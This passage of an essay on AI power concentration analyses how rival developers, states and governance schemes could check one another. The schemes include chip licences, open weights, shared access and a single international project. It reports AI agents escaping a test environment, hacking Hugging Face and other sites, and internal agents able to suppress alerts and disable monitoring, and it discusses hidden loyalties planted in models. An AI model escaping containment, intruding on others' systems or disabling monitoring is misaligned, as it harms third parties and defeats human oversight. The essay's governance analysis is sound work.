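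Anthropic may still have been ahead. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 completed one simulated network in three of ten attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance. However, the newer version also completed a second simulated network, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. Neither network had active defenders, so the tests can't show whether either model could break into a well-protected company.

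Anthropic's restriction therefore gave its chosen defenders a head start of at most a few weeks on the first test. Competition ended one company's control over who had this level of skill, which is a benefit for anyone worried about gatekeepers, but it also meant that the restriction stopped protecting people as soon as OpenAI began selling a comparable product.

OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra in September. It classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its safety framework. It said only a small group of testers would get full access to Astra's hacking abilities, and the version it sold refused advanced hacking requests. OpenAI wrote the framework and chose the testers. A hospital that wanted full access to find weaknesses in its own network would have needed OpenAI's permission, and would have had no say in who else got it.

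### Harm to people who had agreed to nothing

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped their isolated test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find material that would help with the test. About 700 agents took part. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the activity inside Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and that the company found no effect on customers' content beyond five datasets apparently linked to such tests.

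Hugging Face's own security team noticed the attack. Thomas Wolf, one of its founders, described the investigation in ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish news report. The team first saw many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy, and soon realised that the attacker was not an ordinary human. It tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safety restrictions blocked the work, so it switched to an open-weight model that it could adapt and run itself. Access to different kinds of models helped Hugging Face, though Wolf acknowledged that the same openness can help attackers.

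| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9–13 July | Agents carry out the recorded actions |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 3 August | Fifteen states demand information from OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a detailed account |
| October | California's attorney general issues a subpoena |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

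The public learned of the attack within three days of its end, and five days later learned whose agents were involved. Other incidents took longer to come out. OpenAI didn't disclose until late September that its agents had probed US government sites during the summer. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California's complaint also says that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The complaint says that by November OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80. A loss of control isn't necessarily a successful attack, and no court has tested these claims.

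State officials have applied much of the pressure. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced the demand from 15 states. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that California accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that it had engaged constructively and that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. If so, OpenAI's rivals have a reason to stay quiet, because a tough precedent would apply to them too.

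California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each of two named defendants $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The court might count violations very differently, though. An order restricting how OpenAI trains and tests its models could cost it far more than those fines.

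### Intended use and accidents

*5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI. If OpenAI's managers never chose to attack Hugging Face, a threat of retaliation could only have made them take more care beforehand, because there was no decision to attack for it to deter.

How careful an owner is depends partly on who pays for accidents. Suppose Tern, the invented AI developer, could spend $10 million to prevent an accident that would cost other people $100 million. If Tern expects a fine of $400,000, it has little financial reason to spend the money. It might still do so to protect its reputation or because its managers care about the harm, but a rival that skips the precaution can move faster.

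An owner may also fail to stop its systems in time. California alleges in its complaint that on 20 September, after OpenAI tightened its security, another agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes but let the run continue for two more hours, until human reviewers stepped in. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state also cites OpenAI's own finding that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

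Outsiders may not be able to tell an accident from an attack, because the owner holds most of the records. If rivals excused every claimed accident, a dishonest owner could order an attack and blame its agents, but treating every one as deliberate could lead them to retaliate over a mistake and start a worse conflict. OpenAI published independent reports on the July attack as well as its own, which makes its account more credible.

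### When rivals can deter one another

An owner that cares only about its own gains and losses will hold back if

p × L > G

where G is what it would gain from the act, L is what it would lose if rivals punished it, and p is the chance that they do. Suppose Tern could gain 10 by breaking into the network of its rival Petrel, and would lose 40 if punished. If rivals have a 90% chance of noticing, a 90% chance of then identifying Tern and an 80% chance of then responding, p is about 65%. Tern's expected loss is 26, so it leaves Petrel alone. If each of those chances is 50%, p is 12.5% and the expected loss is only 5, so Tern goes ahead.

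Deterrence works best when rivals can see the act and tell which owner is responsible. Hugging Face could see that someone was attacking it, but the public learned who was responsible when OpenAI announced it. An owner that had planned the attack would have had strong reason to keep quiet. A hidden loyalty in a model might be undetectable until someone used it.

The response also has to come before the act gives the owner a lasting advantage. California sued 18 weeks after the agents' last recorded action. Tern's landlord, Northgate, could respond in minutes, but only if it knew what Tern was doing. Later punishment can still deter the owner, as long as the owner expects to remain weak enough to be punished. If Tern could disable every rival's data centre and ignore the courts, L would fall to almost nothing.

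*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, argues that nuclear deterrence depends on forces that can survive a first strike and still hit back. By the same reasoning, rival AI owners would deter each other better if they had separate data centres, suppliers and software, so that one attack could not disable them all. If deterrence fails, it matters whether anyone can undo the damage. A court can order an owner to restore access to a service, but it can't reliably undo a theft of weights.

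| Act | Visible? | Attributable? | Reversible? | Slower than a response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing satellite service during a battle | Yes, to the army | Yes | The service is; a lost battle may not be | Usually not |
| Limiting who can use a model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| An intrusion by AI agents | Sometimes | Sometimes, often with the owner's help | Partly | Often not |
| Planting a hidden loyalty | Possibly not until someone uses it | Doubtful | Perhaps, if someone finds it first | Only if someone finds it first |

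Even when all four conditions hold, rivals have reason to deter mainly attacks on themselves. California's complaint also cites alleged incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and RubyGems, a public library of software. Neither has frontier compute it could use to threaten OpenAI, and a rival developer would gain little from a damaging fight on their behalf.

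## Proposals to make divided ownership binding

Few AI companies would start a damaging fight to protect an online encyclopedia, so several researchers have proposed arrangements that would stop an owner from acting alone, or at least leave other people better able to resist. Most have not been put into practice.

### Shared access and several suppliers

Forethought recommends that developers share dangerous capabilities with several independent parties, chosen to suit each capability. People who secure critical systems would get hacking tools before anyone else. Employees and auditors would get the AI that does AI research, so they could look for hidden loyalties with tools as good as any used to plant them. Strategic advice would go to almost everyone or, if that was too dangerous, at least to all political parties and foreign governments.

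This ends one party's exclusive access, but it doesn't make anyone's consent necessary. An opposition party with an account can't stop the government from using the same model, and the developer could close the account. Forethought therefore also wants contracts that let either the developer or the government veto especially dangerous projects. For relations between countries, it suggests something like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States promised not to use atomic bombs against anyone without each other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945. After the war the United States needed British help much less, and in January 1948 it negotiated an end to the veto.

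Forethought also proposes that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, although one supplier's robots might still be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing. A stricter rule would require two suppliers' systems to approve every order. Suppose each of two suppliers independently has a 1% chance of harbouring a hidden loyalty. If each supplies some of the robots, the chance that some robots are compromised is about 2%. If both systems must approve each order, a plotter needs both to be compromised, and the chance of that is 0.01%. However, a fault in either system can then block a lawful order, so an army might switch off the second system in a battle.

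Having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to get around one supplier's refusal. The US Defense Department had other companies to turn to when Anthropic refused its terms. An arrangement that protects a government from a treacherous supplier can therefore weaken a supplier resisting an abusive government, unless the law requires every supplier's consent.

### Open weights and required diffusion

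Vitalik Buterin wants governments to force technology to spread, and gives examples such as the European rule that made phone makers adopt a common charging port. The strongest rule of this kind for AI would be a requirement to publish model weights.

Publishing a model's weights would still leave those with more chips better able to use it. Suppose a company has a million chips, a university has 100, and each running copy of the model needs ten. The company can run 100,000 copies and the university ten. If finding a flaw in a bank's software takes 1,000 days of work by one copy, the company needs about 15 minutes and the university needs 100 days. The university would also struggle to train a successor. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that a small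 budget makes it harder to run experiments, train bigger models and serve many users.

Open weights make their users more independent, since no company can withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded. Hugging Face's security team benefited from this when closed models refused to help it analyse an attack. But having a copy doesn't give its holder a veto over what others do with theirs.

Publishing a model's weights also ends the developer's power to refuse or cut off a dangerous user. Users can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If a million people download a model and each has a one in a million chance of attempting a mass attack with it, the chance of at least one attempt is about 63%. The harm would depend on how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do and on how well others can defend themselves.

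A shortage of compute limits attackers too, but some attacks need only a few good answers from a model. Open weights therefore do least to balance power where the outcome depends on how many copies each side can run, and they carry the greatest risk where one copy is enough. Delaying publication gives defenders time to prepare, but the best open-weight models already trail the frontier by only several months, so a duty to publish after a year would change little. A duty to publish immediately would give attackers the model on the same day as defenders.

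### Training by many small owners

People with small amounts of compute could pool it to train a model together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from a hyperscaler training one model across several of its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* explains that a company might link scattered sites because no single place has enough spare electricity. The company would still own all the sites.

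The main technical obstacle to training over the internet is slow connections, because the computers must keep exchanging updates to the weights. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that with a simple method and typical home connections, training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take 5,000 years. Newer methods compress the updates and let each computer do up to 500 rounds of work between exchanges. These methods are less efficient, and by a rough extrapolation, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as one data centre to get the same result.

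Epoch AI thinks that decentralised training of a frontier model is probably feasible, but doubts that anyone could assemble enough chips. At the end of 2025, the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The largest active network was about 300 times less powerful than a frontier data centre. Decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs fivefold, so decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI estimates from the size of the largest volunteer computing project and the Bitcoin network that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but it doesn't expect them to catch up this decade.

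Two training runs reported in 2026 show progress, though the results come from their own developers. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that anyone could help to train, and reports that the run was substantially larger than earlier ones conducted over the internet. The model performed about as well as some models of similar size trained in data centres, though the paper reports that the comparisons were not fully controlled. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 computers, mostly with consumer chips, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens (fragments of text) in 40 days. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, that took about 2.6 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/20,000 of the number that Epoch AI's figures imply for Grok 4.

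In *Agora*, each participant only ever holds one section of the model's weights, so nobody should be able to run the model alone. But since anyone may join, a person who joined many times might be able to collect every section. A participant who objects to how others use the model can leave, but someone else can take over their section.

### Chips that need other people's signatures

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose building agreements into the chips themselves. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", which would work roughly like this:

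1. It sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read everything that goes in or out.
2. It signs statements about what the chip has done, such as how much computation went into a model, without revealing the model.
3. It can block the chip from running unless certain conditions are met.
4. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate mechanism erases the secret keys and can permanently disable the chip.

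One possible condition is an operating licence, a digital signature that expires after a set time. Petrie and colleagues consider expiry the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because an owner could block a stop signal sent to the chip.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that blocs of states could use such licences to give each other a veto. They expect the blocs to use it rarely. Its main purpose would be to give blocs that are behind in AI some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

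Suppose blocs A, B and C own 50, 30 and 20 units of compute, and every chip needs a new licence each month. A wants to train a model that would put it far ahead. The outcome depends on how many blocs must sign each licence.

| Signatures needed | Can A go ahead alone? | Who can stop A's chips? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | Yes, by signing its own licences | Nobody, without A's agreement | There is no check |
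| Two of three | No, it needs B or C | B and C together | Two blocs can coerce the third |
| All three | No, it needs B and C | B or C alone | One bloc can bring everything to a halt |

If all three must sign, B can refuse, and A's chips stop when their licences run out. A then has a strong reason to offer B the new model or to postpone the training run. But C, although it is the weakest of the three, could also demand ten of A's units in exchange for its signature. If A refused and each withheld its signature from the other, both would lose their AI, including any their hospitals were using. Even without extortion, if each bloc had an independent 10% chance of refusing in a given month, there would be a 27% chance that at least one refused.

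If two signatures are enough to renew a licence, C can't block the others on its own. But A and B could renew each other's licences and withhold C's until it handed over half its chips. B and C could do the same to A. In Niou and Ordeshook's model, a bloc with exactly half of all the resources cannot lose to the others, but here it can, because the other two can withhold its licence however many chips it has.

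The licence period also determines how quickly a refusal takes effect. With monthly licences, A could complete a three-week attack before the chips shut down. Daily licences would allow a faster response, but a dispute or technical fault would then shut down the chips almost immediately.

Aarne and Petrie identify a worse possibility, in which a bloc that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to approve software updates for everyone else's. If those updates were compulsory, that bloc would soon be the only one with working AI. One remedy is to let a majority of blocs, or even a single one, extend the life of the old software. Another is to design the chips to always allow a set of basic uses, such as small clusters or models already judged safe. That would keep hospitals running, but it would be technically difficult, and any mistake in the permanent rules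 would be hard to fix.

#### Sharing a model for good

The same hardware could let A give B lasting use of a model without giving B the weights. A would encrypt the model so that it ran only on particular chips in B's territory. B could use the model in private and A could not revoke B's access, but B could not copy it, retrain it or remove its safeguards. B would be more secure than a customer using a paid interface, but would have less freedom than if it had downloaded the weights.

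But B would still have only 30 units of compute to run the model on, and the model would become outdated if A didn't share its successors. The chips could in theory block a new model from running until A had shared it, but Aarne and Petrie think this would be hard without a trusted third party. They think states would more likely enforce sharing by other means, perhaps with A charging a market price.

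#### Limits on training

Guarantee processors could also enforce a cap on the computation used to train a model. Each processor would attach to its results a signed record of the computation used so far, and the next would add its own work to the total. Any processor that received work over the cap would stop.

A cap would slow a bloc that was pulling ahead by training larger models, but it would not limit improvements in algorithms. If algorithms became twice as efficient each year, a training run at the cap would, after three years, match one that used eight times as much compute at the start. Bloc A could also use its extra compute to run more AI researchers, find better algorithms and keep them secret. A limit on each bloc's total compute would restrict this research more directly, and Aarne and Petrie think tracking chip sales would be enough to enforce one. But the blocs would have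 to agree on the limits, and Bloc A is unlikely to accept equal ones.

#### Whether the blocs would keep the agreement

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model with two blocs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, and winning an unrestricted race is worth U. Let d be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and w the chance that whoever breaks the agreement first would win if it doesn't. Losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing. A bloc gains by breaking the agreement only if

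U × (1 − d) × w > 1

If U is 1.5 and d is 10%, a bloc needs about a 74% chance of winning to make cheating worthwhile. If U is 2, a 56% chance is enough. The formula also implies that cheating never pays, however good the odds of winning, once d is above 1 − 1/U, which is a third when U is 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/U, which agrees with their own formula only when U is 2.)

These results depend heavily on how much leaders want to win and how dangerous they think a race would be, both of which are hard to measure. The model also leaves open how quickly the other side would notice cheating. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only verifies what chips do could be more stable than one that also restricts them. If one side cheats, the other can start racing immediately, but if its chips were restricted, it would first have to find a way to unlock them.

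#### What exists already

Petrie and colleagues described a design in April 2025, when some of its parts already existed, including chips that encrypt their data and prove which software they are running. Researchers had also used such chips to test a model without showing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. Securing the system against a determined government is much harder, and Petrie and colleagues expected adequate physical security and verification software to take several years to develop. Inspectors would also have to watch the chip factories and look for secret stocks of ordinary chips.

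Even a perfect guarantee processor could not always recognise misuse, which often depends on what someone does with the result. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for software flaws, which looks the same whether the user intends to repair them or exploit them. Under a licence system, a government that controlled the licences in its own territory could also switch off the processors of a company, university or newspaper that displeased it.

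### Selling shares to the world

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes dividing the shares in AI companies instead of their chips. Investors anywhere could buy into the companies that develop AGI, perhaps with a 20% limit for any one country. The home government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. If powerful people in many countries owned shares, they would have a reason to defend the companies' property rights, and rival states might feel less need to race or to sabotage the leader.

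But a share of the profits can come with very little control. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with one, ten and 1,000 votes each. Suppose the public holds 900 million one-vote shares and the founders hold one million 1,000-vote shares. The founders would then have 53% of the votes but a claim to only about 0.1% of the profits. Even equal voting rights might leave a few institutions with much of the power, because many people invest through funds. Bostrom cites an estimate that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies that make up the S&P 500.

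Shareholders are badly placed to intervene quickly. They can replace directors at a meeting, but they can't switch off a data centre, and they may not know what it is doing. Bostrom suggests putting some data centres in other countries, whose governments could seize them if the home government broke its promises. That would give those governments a check on the home government through physical control of the chips rather than their shares.

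Bostrom argues that wide shareholding would still be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude almost 96% of the world's people. He estimates the Gini coefficient of world share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, compared with 0.96 for a national project in which only Americans had stakes, all of them equal. Both figures indicate extreme inequality, and comparing them equates money with influence, although a poor American can vote in elections and a poor shareholder has almost no say in a company.

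The proposal is easier to carry out than most because much of it already exists. Bostrom calls it "basically the status quo" and says he doesn't hold it with great conviction. People can already buy shares in Meta and in Google's parent company, Alphabet, but founders hold the controlling votes in both. If the same investors owned shares in every AI company, the companies might behave much as if they owned shares in one another, with less danger of a race but also less reason to expose misconduct.

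### Separating clouds from models

Competition law could make rivals more independent by forbidding the owner of a large cloud business from also developing frontier models. Google, for example, would have to separate its data centres from Google DeepMind. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman recommend this kind of structural separation in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), along with rules requiring cloud companies to treat their customers equally. Forethought also favours having separate companies at different stages of production.

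Separating ownership of chips from ownership of models would make some actions depend on a second party's consent. A developer with no chips of its own can't keep running a model if the chip owner cuts off access. The chip owner would have less reason to abuse this power because it would have no competing model to favour. But it would still want the developer's payments, and it might still see only electricity use and network traffic. In the hypothetical case of Northgate and Tern, separation is already complete, and Northgate still has little reason to protect the government's critics.

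Binding divided ownership would also reduce efficiency. Hart and Moore argue that assets which are useful only together should have one owner, and Google designs its chips and models together. A developer that feared losing its lease might invest less, or try to build its own data centres, which the law would then have to prevent.

American railways show how companies can get around a separation. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they produced, partly to stop those with coal mines from mistreating rival mines. Three years later, the Supreme Court held that a railway could still carry coal from a separate company in which it owned shares. A law that made Google sell DeepMind but let it keep a large stake in Anthropic would have the same gap.

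Antitrust cases are also slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and got a decision on remedies in September 2025. The government had asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, but dropped that request in March 2025. A lawsuit can change ownership before a crisis, but takes too long to help during one.

### The case for a single project

Some researchers would replace competing frontier AI projects with a single one under strong outside control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI and limiting the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. Its model is Intelsat, which a group of countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites together. The American member began with about 61% of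 the votes, but a later agreement capped any member's vote at 40%.

A monopoly would end the race between developers and leave fewer places to steal weights from. If the project refused to help a government track its critics, that government could not buy the service from another developer. Inspectors could also concentrate on one organisation.

Critics usually reply that a single project would have no rival with both the skill and the motive to expose its misconduct. Forethought adds that the project's AI auditors might share any hidden loyalty they were supposed to find, and that the army and the government would depend on one AI supplier.

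Supporters can answer that the power to consent can be divided within a project as well as between companies. Forethought suggests oversight by courts, legislative committees and allied countries, and having several organisations sell access to the project's models. If five governments held keys to the data centres and four had to agree before a new model could run, any two could block a dangerous release. That is a stronger veto than five separate companies have over one another. This arrangement could fail in the same ways as the chip licences, through deadlock or through four governments combining against the fifth.

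The host country is the harder problem because, if most of the data centres are on its territory, it could send in troops and take the keys. Spreading the data centres across several countries would help but would give thieves and spies more targets. Bostrom doubts that governments could agree on an international project in time, and notes that no international organisation was running a frontier AI effort when he wrote. A national project would be easier to create but would not give other countries a veto.

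A single project is therefore most attractive if the main danger is a race and governments can set up the vetoes before the project becomes powerful enough to ignore them. If the project would in practice answer to one country's leader, keeping several companies is probably safer, even though they are imperfect checks.

### The proposals and the five conditions

The table compares what each proposal would do for the conditions of a working check if it went roughly as planned.

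| Proposal | Similar strength | Independence | Ability to see | Willingness to act | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared access | Narrows gaps in skill but not in compute | Weak if the developer can withdraw access | Better, especially for auditors | Depends on who gets access | Fast only with a veto |
| Several military suppliers | Prevents reliance on one | Fails if they all use one model | Each can monitor the others | Contracts may discourage refusal | Immediate if two must approve each order |
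| Open weights | Equal weights, very unequal compute | Strong | Users can study the model but not what others do with it | Unchanged | No power to stop anyone |
| Training by many small owners | Far below the frontier | Strong, if participants are really separate | Good for the run itself | Participants can leave, but others can replace them | Slow |
| Licensed chips | Caps could slow a leader | Each bloc needs the others' signatures | Good for what chips can measure | Strong, but open to extortion | When the licence expires |
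| Wide shareholding | Unchanged | Weaker if investors own every rival | Some financial disclosure | Profits discourage interference | Slow |
| Separate clouds and models | Could divide the largest companies | Stronger | Still poor | Landlords still want rent | Minutes to use, years to establish |
| Single project | No rivals | Depends on its overseers | Good if inspectors have full access | Depends on the governments involved | Fast if approval comes before use |

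Licensed chips and a well-designed single project come closest to requiring consent before an owner acts, but both give most of the new power to governments. They would do little to help the critics in the invented case, whose own interior ministry is using a model to track them. A guarantee processor probably couldn't distinguish the ministry's list of critics from an ordinary mailing list, and other governments might not care. The critics would gain more from Forethought's proposal that developers tell legislators from every major party who is using their models and for what. The ministry could still compile its list, but an opposition politician might find out and take the evidence to court.
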